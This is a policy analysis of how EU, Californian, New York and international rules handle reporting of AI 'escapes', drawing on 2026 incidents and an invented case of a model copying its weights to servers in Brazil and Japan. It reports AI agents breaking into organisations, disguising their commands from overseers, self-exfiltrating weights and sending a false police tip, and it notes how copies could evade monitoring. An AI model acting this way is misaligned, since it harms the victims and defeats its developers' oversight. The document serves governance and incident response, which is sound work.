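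But the explanation does not justify waiting a month. OpenAI included only a few facts in its email and offered to send the rest later, so it could have sent the email in August instead of September. The flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it on 15 September, so for more than a month OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the owner did not know about. Anyone else who found it could have used it. If OpenAI had told Services Australia within a day of recording the breach, as it did with JFrog's flaw, the agency could have started work on its own flaw four weeks earlier.

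Faster notification would not have helped with the first 54 days, though. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied that attack, so the system may do less well on an unfamiliar one. The company aims to notify its own staff within 30 minutes when the system finds something worrying. It also plans to notify affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no time limit.

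## Who must report an AI escape under present rules

When an AI system escapes, its developer may have to tell a regulator in the European Union and, in narrower circumstances, one in California. Neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers the system entered, or the regulator to warn a foreign government.

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. On a Monday, a Californian company discovers that one of its models has taken its own weights out of secure storage and set up a working copy on a rented server in Brazil. So far the copy has harmed nobody.

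### The European deadlines

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate. They must do so "without undue delay", but the article sets no fixed deadline.

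A voluntary code of practice sets specific reporting deadlines, and providers may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the deadlines. Meta did not sign, so it must report without undue delay but has not committed to specific deadlines.

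The code, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets four time limits for a first report:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights".
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

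Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the incident. A company gets longer to report a death than a break-in, presumably because the drafters thought that it takes longer to connect a death to a model and that a break-in is more likely to spread in the meantime.

The code defines exfiltration as access to a model's weights, or their transfer from secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". It is the only rule discussed here that was plainly written with self-copying in mind. The Californian company would have to report by Saturday even if the copy in Brazil did not work, because access to the weights is enough. But the definition fits open models badly. If a system downloads its own published weights and starts them on someone else's server,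 nothing has left secure storage. The five-day limit could then apply to the company only if the system had also broken into the server.

The first report should cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. A company that lacks some of this information can send the report anyway and note what is missing. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. This staged reporting resembles the two-stage warning in the nuclear convention, and it leaves companies little excuse to wait until an investigation is complete. The list has no separate entry for the countries where affected computers or copies are located, although a government deciding whom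 to warn would need that information first.

### Whether EU law covered the attack on Hugging Face

The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident is narrower than the code's list suggests. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, it requires an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
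- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, say the attack on Hugging Face arguably meets none of these. It killed or injured nobody, and a site that hosts AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. They add that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but that the guidance is not binding.

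Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree. They argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this attack was reportable, though future incidents may not be.

There are at least two ways to reach their conclusion about the attack. The agents used other people's passwords and access keys, so one could argue that the attack infringed EU data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. The strength of this argument depends on whose data the agents reached and whether EU law applied to it. One could also argue that stolen code and weeks of repairs amount to serious harm to property, but that argument is harder to make if "property" means physical things.

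The code doesn't settle the dispute, because under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail over the code's own terms. A company could therefore argue that the five-day limit applies only to breaches that have already led to one of the Act's four results. On that reading, the company with a copy in Brazil would have nothing to report until the copy did some damage. This seems a poor reading, since the code expressly lists weights that leave by the model's own action, and it would have little reason to if the loss alone never counted. But a company could still make the argument in good faith, and apparently no court has ruled on it.

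The Act may also not cover models that a company is still testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that providers' duties apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment someone places a product on the market. A model still in testing has not reached that moment, even if it has broken into a real company.

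The Commission has the better case on reporting, because the code, which OpenAI signed, refers to serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Gori's doubt matters more for penalties. The AI Office can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but such an order achieves little against a model that was never on sale there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also answer such an order by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company fixes the problem.

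OpenAI did tell the Commission about the Hugging Face attack. Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, so it must have told the Commission within about a day, well within the code's five-day limit.

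### What the AI Office has done about it

OpenAI did not treat every escape this way. In May its agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers made the episode public in September and said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). It had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

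Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That seems right, and the law leaves room for that reading. Soares said the Act required the missing RubyGems report, but Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is accurate, it is hard to say which of the four results the agents caused.

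The AI Office has been able to investigate providers formally since 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients.

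In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, spoke about such requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked them to the recent escapes. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins, and the Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

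Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as the subjects. These closely match the August requests, so she was probably describing the same ones. If so, the Office may be checking the companies' general safety practices more than reconstructing what happened in July. Fischer and Presta call the step an investigation, which is fair in a loose sense, but a request for information comes before formal proceedings. The recipient must answer, and the Commission can fine it for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model. By the end of November there was no public sign that the Office had done so or that the Commission had fined anyone over an escape.

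### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

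The deadlines matter less than the definition, which has four branches:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

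A catastrophic risk is, in short, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's control.

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. The first three branches are easy to rule out because nobody was hurt and no published estimate of the damage is close to $1 billion.

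The fourth is more open to dispute. METR found that some agents had disguised the commands they ran, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure break-ins, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests doesn't obviously apply. One could also argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company together show an increased risk of something much worse. The officials' view is still more natural, because the law requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, and METR described the disguised commands as minor.

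The company with a copy in Brazil would be in a similar position. The weights left without permission, but nobody has died or been injured, so the first and third branches do not apply. The company would have to report only if the model had deceived it while escaping and the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cautious company might well decide that this condition was met, since a model running where its developer cannot stop it has clearly evaded control. A company that preferred not to report could argue that this copy had shown no sign of being able to kill 50 people.

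New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both cut the reporting window to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition, and no escape so far has clearly met that definition. New York's legislature had passed a wider text in 2025. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request and the "escape" of a model's weights, as long as the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Before the law became final, the governor negotiated changes that moved the definition towards California's. The earlier text would have fitted Hugging Face and the Brazilian copy better, though people would still have argued about what counts as demonstrable evidence.

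At the end of November 2026, the United States still had no federal law that clearly required companies to report AI escapes. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four cosponsors from both parties had introduced the FRONTIER Act (the final R stands for "Reporting") on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Time limit | Hugging Face attack | The copy in Brazil |
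|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Disputed | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | The same | 5 days for a breach or for weights that leave | Yes, on the better reading | Yes, on the better reading |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in danger | No, according to state officials | Only if deception shows a higher risk of catastrophe |
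| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours | Probably not | As in California |

All these time limits start only once the company knows of the incident. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September, and the police heard in early October. They complained of a delay of about two months. Even a 24-hour limit would have shortened only the part of that delay that came after detection.

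### What governments have asked for without a statute

The American federal government has mostly relied on demands and guidance. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. No statute backed this demand, so a company that ignored it would risk the administration's displeasure, and perhaps its government contracts, but not a fine for late reporting. At its first formal meeting soon afterwards, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

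The day after that meeting, the National Security Agency, the cyber defence agency CISA and the standards institute NIST issued voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. The practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's measures to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Hoefer explains that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

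This definition suits escapes far better than the statutory ones. It covers the Hugging Face attack and the Brazilian copy without any argument about deaths or property, and it probably covers the visa applications too. Each of the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would now count as a control incident or at least as a "near-miss", the agencies' term for an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. The agencies offer channels for reporting near-misses too.

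The practices exclude cases where an outsider's hostile instructions are the primary cause. If a criminal tricks an agent into copying its weights to Brazil, the developer would have to treat it as an ordinary cyberattack, even though the result on the Brazilian server may be the same as if the agent had acted on its own. The exclusion makes sense for engineers who want to learn why models misbehave. But a receiving government has little reason to care about the cause in the first few days, when the developer may not know it either.

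Companies are also asked to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, analyse root causes and strengthen their controls before they restart a system. These requests are sensible given METR's findings on disguised commands, but a company that wants to stay silent can legally ignore them.

In Australia, where OpenAI took about a month to report the Medicare breach, an official review has made 18 recommendations. Australia cannot use them to penalise a foreign developer for a late warning unless it turns them into law or writes them into contracts. It has some leverage through contracts because AI companies want to sell to its government.

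### The case for leaving it to companies

Much of what the public knows about the 2026 escapes comes from reports that no law clearly required. OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face attack and gave outside researchers access, and Anthropic itself told the American government about the visa applications. Companies can also report events that a legislature did not foresee. For example, someone drafting a definition in 2025 would probably not have thought of a model filling in a visa form on the wrong website.

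Supporters of voluntary reporting also worry that penalties would make reports less candid. Hoefer points out that a frank report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that faces a penalty may have lawyers write the shortest report that complies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the American policy institute IAPS, proposes addressing this with "safe harbours", rules that protect a company from liability arising from its participation in a reporting scheme. The EU's protection is much weaker. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court could presumably still rely on the facts in it.

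Companies also have arrangements among themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement, made through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, under which participants including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information on exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. An escape could involve all three, but the agreement has no category for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, and it is unclear how much companies use it. In May 2026, however, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) included autonomous action and loss of control among the risks that call for timely notification.

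The incidents of 2026 are evidence against relying on a purely voluntary system, though. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. Outside researchers revealed the RubyGems episode. OpenAI disclosed quickly in the Hugging Face case, where Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, but slowly in the Medicare case, which nobody outside the company knew about. These are only two cases, but they are consistent with companies disclosing more readily when they think the news will come out anyway.

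Mandatory and voluntary reporting can also work together. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considered the role of each, drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. In American aviation, airlines must report accidents to a federal investigator, while pilots can report close calls to a separate programme run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The programme works partly because NASA does not regulate airlines. The AI Office lacks this separation, because it can fine the AI companies that report to it.

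GovAI wants a broader duty with some of this protection built in. Its brief starts from the observation that the public learned of recent escapes from researchers, companies and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
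4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two would do the most to address the gaps in the present definitions. A duty to report near misses might have alerted a regulator in May to the agents' unauthorised internet access, although OpenAI's own staff missed its importance and a regulator might have missed it too. A company that runs billions of agent sessions could also report more near misses than a small office could handle, unless the rule set a minimum level of seriousness. The definition would then be open to the same kind of argument as before.

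Tracing agents to their source would help victims most directly. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know whose agent was responsible. If the agents' traffic had carried a reliable mark of its source, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI on the first day. However, an agent trying to hide might remove such a mark, and if a copy ran on its own server, there would be no developer's system to add one.

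None of the seven recommendations deals with what a government should do once it has a report that concerns another country.

### From one State to another

No treaty specifically requires a State to warn another of an AI escape. A few existing rules come close, and the strongest is a European cybersecurity law that does not mention AI escapes.

Under the EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, organisations in listed sectors, such as cloud computing, energy and health, must send their national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. If the incident concerns two or more Member States, Article 23 requires the national authority, where appropriate, to inform the other affected States and the EU's cybersecurity agency without undue delay. So if a self-copying model crippled a cloud company in Germany and this affected customers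 in France, Germany would normally have to tell France.

This duty between States is binding, but it applies only if the organisation that suffers the incident notices it and finds it serious enough to report. A copy that sat on a rented server without causing disruption would not trigger the duty, and countries outside the EU have no right to be notified under it.

If the Californian company reported its missing weights to the AI Office on Saturday, the Office would know that a copy was running in Brazil, but the AI Act would not require it to tell Brazil. Article 78 only allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports on to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign governments.

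Parties to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI are to exchange information "as appropriate" about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention has no emergency procedure, time limit or duty to warn a particular State.

The remaining possible source of a duty is customary law. A government that knew a copy was about to damage a Brazilian hospital and kept silent would be in a position similar to Albania's in the Corfu Channel case. Brazil could argue that the duty to warn of a known danger covers computer programs as well as mines. But the International Law Commission's articles on transboundary harm cover only physical consequences, and governments disagree about how far a State must act to stop harmful computer activity that starts on its territory. In 2021 a UN group of government experts treated such action as a voluntary norm. The group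 also advised the affected State to notify the State from which the activity comes, which is the reverse of Article 17. That advice suits an ordinary hack, which the victim usually notices first, but it would not have helped Australia in August, when OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and the Australian government did not.

Governments have begun to set up channels that could carry a warning. Since 2024 the UN has run a directory of national contacts for serious computer incidents, which States join voluntarily. Axios reported that the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. It also announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government seems to have published what counts as an incident or how quickly one must tell the other. There is no public report that either has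 used the channel, but its messages may be kept private.

Even an informal channel could still be useful, because the two countries have most of the leading AI developers and a reason to fear misreading each other. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message that it was an accident might prevent retaliation. The channel would not help countries outside it, such as Brazil or Australia.

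A call issued in Paris in November 2026 refers to "early warning systems". A call is normally a political statement, not a treaty. It may lead signatories to build such systems, but it does not by itself oblige them under international law to report an escape, and it places even weaker expectations on governments that did not sign.

In the invented case, Brazil would learn of the copy only if somebody chose to tell it. The company, the AI Office, or an official in Washington who had heard from the company might do so, but each could reasonably assume that one of the others already had.

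## Whether the Article 17 model suits self-copying AI

A rule for self-copying AI could keep the outline of Article 17, under which a government that learns of an escape warns other governments and discusses the response with them. Most of the details would need to change, and the harm threshold would not work at all. Article 17 covers only living things, so the conclusions below are inferences from its wording and from the AI escapes of 2026.

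| Element of Article 17 | Verdict for self-copying AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Needs changing | The developer usually learns of the escape before its government does |
| Jurisdiction | Needs changing | The developer, the data centre and the new host may be in three different States |
| Harm threshold | Fails | The copy may be out of reach by the time anyone can show that harm is likely |
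| Affected States | Needs changing | A copy could move to almost any country with suitable computers |
| Content | Mostly carries over | The list lacks a location and the technical details needed to find copies |
| Timing | Needs changing | The clock starts with the State, which may hear late or never |
| Consultation | Carries over | Host States need to agree on when and how to act |
| Response | Needs changing | Host States need the developer's help, which Article 17 does not require |

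### Who knows first

The duty in Article 17 begins when a State knows of a release. In the escapes of 2026, the developer or the victim knew first, and Fischer and Presta point out that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report. A duty worded like Article 17 would often not take effect in the United States, because no federal law clearly requires a company to tell the government about an escape.

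Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovene newspaper analysis, raises this problem about the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September. Neither government gets the information it would need from its own companies. The White House accord of the same month commits American developers to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to inform regulators and sets no deadlines. China has more power over its companies but divides supervision among several agencies, and many of its best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

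Governments could also look for escapes themselves. Delo puts the yearly budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million, and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million. More money would help governments test models, but it probably wouldn't help them much in finding a copy on a rented server, because from outside the copy looks like any other customer's program.

A treaty could therefore require each State to make its developers report an escape within hours. A stricter version would treat the State as knowing anything a developer has known for a day. States would then gain nothing by not asking developers about escapes, but few governments would accept being in breach over something a company had hidden from them, so the reporting duty alone is more realistic.

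### Which State must give the warning

Suppose that the Californian company's agent in the earlier invented case copied itself to a rented server in Japan as well as to Brazil, and that it was running in a Canadian data centre when it made both copies.

Under Article 17, the State where the release happens must warn the others, so the duty would fall on Canada. Canadian officials would find this hard because they do not supervise the company, and the owner of the data centre may know only that a customer rented some chips. The United States could get the facts from the company more easily, but a literal copy of Article 17 would put no duty on it.

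*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. When developers train a system in one country and run it in a second, and it affects a third, each authority sees only part of what happens. The authority that can see the problem may also have no power to act on it.

The simplest fix is to give the main duty to the State where the developer is based, and a back-up duty to any other State that learns of the escape. States would then receive some warnings twice, which would do little harm.

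Article 17 does handle one part of the problem well, because the duty to notify falls on the State where the latest release occurred, regardless of fault. If the copy in Japan made another in Singapore, Japan would have to warn Singapore once it knew.

### Whether Australia would have received a warning

Article 17 could not have applied to the Medicare breach, which involved no organism and began in a country that is not a Party. Suppose the United States had been bound by the same text, with "AI agent" in place of the organism and "computer systems" in place of biological diversity. It would probably still have had no duty to warn Australia in August 2026, when OpenAI knew about the breach and Australia did not.

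Nothing made public suggests that the American government knew either, so the duty may never have arisen. It is also doubtful that anything crossed a border. The model stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled and sent commands to the Australian website, whereas an escaped fish would have to cross the border itself. A drafter could solve this by covering AI escapes in general as well as self-copying.

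The harm condition is a more serious obstacle. The agent had read parts of some internal files and left a small test file behind. An Australian government review later found that no sensitive personal data was accessed, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Australia could argue that any break-in at a government server is "significant", since in the IUCN guide that word means only more than detectable. The United States could reply that the agent had stopped weeks earlier, so further harm from it was unlikely. The website's flaw had still not been fixed, but any harm through it would have come from whoever used it next.

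Uncertainty would have given Australia a better argument. In August nobody outside OpenAI had checked whether the agent had seen patient records, and a cautious government would have warned Australia for that reason alone. But the test in Article 17 is whether harm is "likely", so a government could have defended saying nothing.

Albanese complained mainly about how late the warning came. A rule that made the delay lawful would be a poor answer to that complaint. The harm threshold also requires the sender to estimate damage on a server that it cannot inspect. The duty would be easier to apply if it arose whenever an agent entered a computer in another State without permission or a copy ran outside its developer's control, regardless of the harm.

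### The case for warning before harm is confirmed

Gomez and colleagues make a fuller argument for a trigger of this kind. They work with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, and published their preprint in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. From existing AI laws and from incident rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, they drew eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. A responder goes through them in order:

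1. **Cause.** Was AI a causal factor? If the evidence is weak, the case stays open while investigators look further.
2. **Scope.** Do the rules exclude the field, as some exclude defence? The framework itself excludes none.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a model with serious potential for misuse got out, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" the system? One yes is enough to escalate.
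4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, the responder adds up the harm from both.
5. **Harm.** Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. **Spread.** Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that other countries must help to stop? If so, escalate.
7. **Permanence.** Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
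8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted disaster reveal a weakness that other developers may share? If so, send an alert.

Escalating a case means mobilising an international response, while an alert only shares information or offers support. Cases that meet none of the criteria go no further.

The third criterion matters most for self-copying because it needs no proof of harm. Gomez and colleagues justify it by three conditions that hold at once: there is little time to intervene, severe and perhaps irreversible harm is probable if nobody acts, and no single actor can see both the danger developing and the harm it causes. For example, a developer may see its weights leave its systems but not what a copy then does on a server abroad. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report lost weights only if they lead to death or injury, which it may have no way of learning about.

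They also propose that responders start from the worst case that the evidence allows. A number *D*, from 0 to 1, represents the share of the earlier state of affairs that nobody can restore. If the developer cannot regain control, *D* is 1 for everything that depends on control, such as repairing the technical damage. Finding out whether the developer can regain control may take days or weeks, so a responder who cannot yet rule out permanent loss should treat the incident as severe and lower the rating later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open has a value of its own when damage may be permanent and its extent is unknown.

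"Likely" is the wrong test here, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that answering a warning costs the recipients $50,000 in staff time. A copy left alone has a 2 per cent chance of doing $20 million of damage, and an early warning would prevent half of it. On average the warning then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $200,000, which is four times its cost. But a 2 per cent chance is not "likely", so the warning would fall below Article 17's threshold even though it is worth sending.

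The third criterion needs tighter wording for open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't shut down the copies that other people run, so the criterion, read literally, would cover every open model. It would work better if it covered only copies that no identifiable person or organisation has chosen to run.

Nobody has really tested the criterion on self-copying either. Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten documented incidents, none of which involved a model copying itself. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. The closest case, in which an agent published defamatory claims about a software maintainer who had rejected its work, led only to an alert. Gomez and colleagues discarded a case of military targeting under a military exclusion, although their second criterion is supposed to exclude nothing.

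The fourth criterion could have determined whether the Medicare breach was escalated. On its own, the breach would probably have led to an alert at most, since the harm was minor, confined to one country and no longer spreading. But it came 22 days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, an American company, and the framework links incidents that share a technical cause and occur within about 30 days of each other. If two break-ins by one developer's agents count as related, there was harm in two countries, which is enough for escalation; otherwise, Australia might have had no warning.

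*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter post by Gomez and Machado, recommends working out who can observe each stage of an incident before setting the triggers. This is sensible because a trigger fails if the person who must apply it cannot see the facts it depends on. Neither the post nor the preprint settles which institution should send or receive the warning. Article 17 does, so it could complement both.

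### When to warn, and how widely

Article 17's deadline, "as soon as the Party knows", is fast enough in principle, but a rule for AI needs a separate deadline for the developer. A reasonable rule would give the developer at most 24 hours to make a short first report and require its government to pass the report on at once. Both could send details later, as under the nuclear convention.

An AI system's next host might be in any country that rents out powerful computers, whereas salmon can reach only the rivers within swimming distance. "Potentially affected States" could therefore mean nearly all States. Under a treaty, States where the developer has found a copy or signs of a break-in could get a direct call with full details. All others could get a short general notice through a central office, much as the IAEA passes on news of a nuclear accident.

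### What draft AI treaties provide

Two draft treaties on advanced AI give this problem little attention. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban the development of superintelligence and set up an international agency to check that States comply. Its first eleven articles contain the main duties and the procedure for disputes, but no duty to warn a State that an escaped AI system may reach it.

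A few clauses come close to Article 17. A Party that discovers a training run above the permitted size must report it to the agency and stop it. Each Party must also set up secure ways to report and contain accidental discoveries in restricted areas of research. In both cases the report goes to the agency and concerns forbidden training or research, not an existing model that has escaped.

The dispute clause is more useful. A State may raise a concern with another State, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. A government that suspected that a copy on its territory had come from abroad would therefore have a right to ask for an explanation. Article 17 gives it no such right before the State of origin has admitted anything. Five days would be too long, though, if the copy were still running.

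The draft relies mainly on monitoring computers. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, must be in a declared facility under inspection. But a copy can run on a smaller cluster. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory (80 each), enough for nine copies of a 140-gigabyte weights file, before allowing for working memory. The monitoring targets large training runs and might never detect a copy of an existing model.

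*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar ban under a coalition led by the United States and China. Its overview of the agreement's main components covers governance, chips, research, the spread of technology and enforcement, but not emergency warnings. The omission is understandable, since both drafts aim to stop dangerous systems from existing. But today's models would remain in use under such a ban, and some have already broken into other organisations' computers.

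### Two copies on rented servers

All the details in this example are invented. Suppose a treaty with the changes suggested above is in force. At 14:00 UTC on Monday, the Californian company confirms that copies of its model are running in São Paulo and Osaka. It telephones the American point of contact at once, and an hour later the United States sends this notification to Brazil and Japan, with a copy to Canada.

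| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Event | Two copies of an AI model are running outside its developer's control. There may be others. |
| Location | One rented server in São Paulo and one in Osaka. Network addresses and customer account numbers are attached. |
| Quantity and traits | A 70-billion-parameter model connected to software tools. The weights take up 140 GB. It can write programs, use websites and rent servers. |
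| Circumstances and date | During a software test in a Canadian data centre, the agent found a password for the weights. It copied them on Sunday between 03:00 and 05:00 UTC. As far as the developer knows, nobody told it to. |
| Intended use | Writing and testing software. |
| Possible harm | None seen so far. The copies may rent more servers or use other passwords that the agent found. The developer cancelled those it knows of at 14:20. |
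| Suggested action | Cut the servers off from the network, then save their memory and disks before switching them off. Look for outgoing transfers of more than 100 GB. |
| Not yet known | Whether the copies can communicate with each other, and how much money they have. |
| Handling | Share with hosting companies and computer emergency teams. Please do not publish before Wednesday. |
| Contacts | An engineer at the developer and an official in Washington, both available day and night. |

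Most of the fields come from Article 17's list, but the location, the unknowns and the handling instructions are additions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, proposes that reports shared between countries describe the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The notification covers all of these, though it contains little evidence at this stage.

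The message arrives at noon in São Paulo. The Brazilian contact telephones the hosting company, whose staff find the account by its number and cut the server's connection. The copy can keep computing but can no longer send or receive data. Staff save its memory and disks for investigators, then search the logs. Sending 140 gigabytes at one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. A transfer of that size should be easy to find because staff have only one account to check, even though other customers also move large files. By mid-afternoon, Brazil could reasonably say whether its copy had made another.

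It is midnight in Osaka. If the Japanese contact answers, the hosting company there can do the same work, but if the message waits until nine in the morning, the copy has nine more hours. If the logs show 140 gigabytes going to a server in Singapore late on Monday evening, Japan can warn Singapore and pass on the American notice with the new address.

American agencies already recommend similar steps to developers for AI control incidents. According to the Russian trade article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), these include isolating the affected systems, revoking passwords and access keys, finding out how far the damage extends, and notifying everyone affected. Hosting companies abroad could take the same steps, but only if someone tells them they have a problem.

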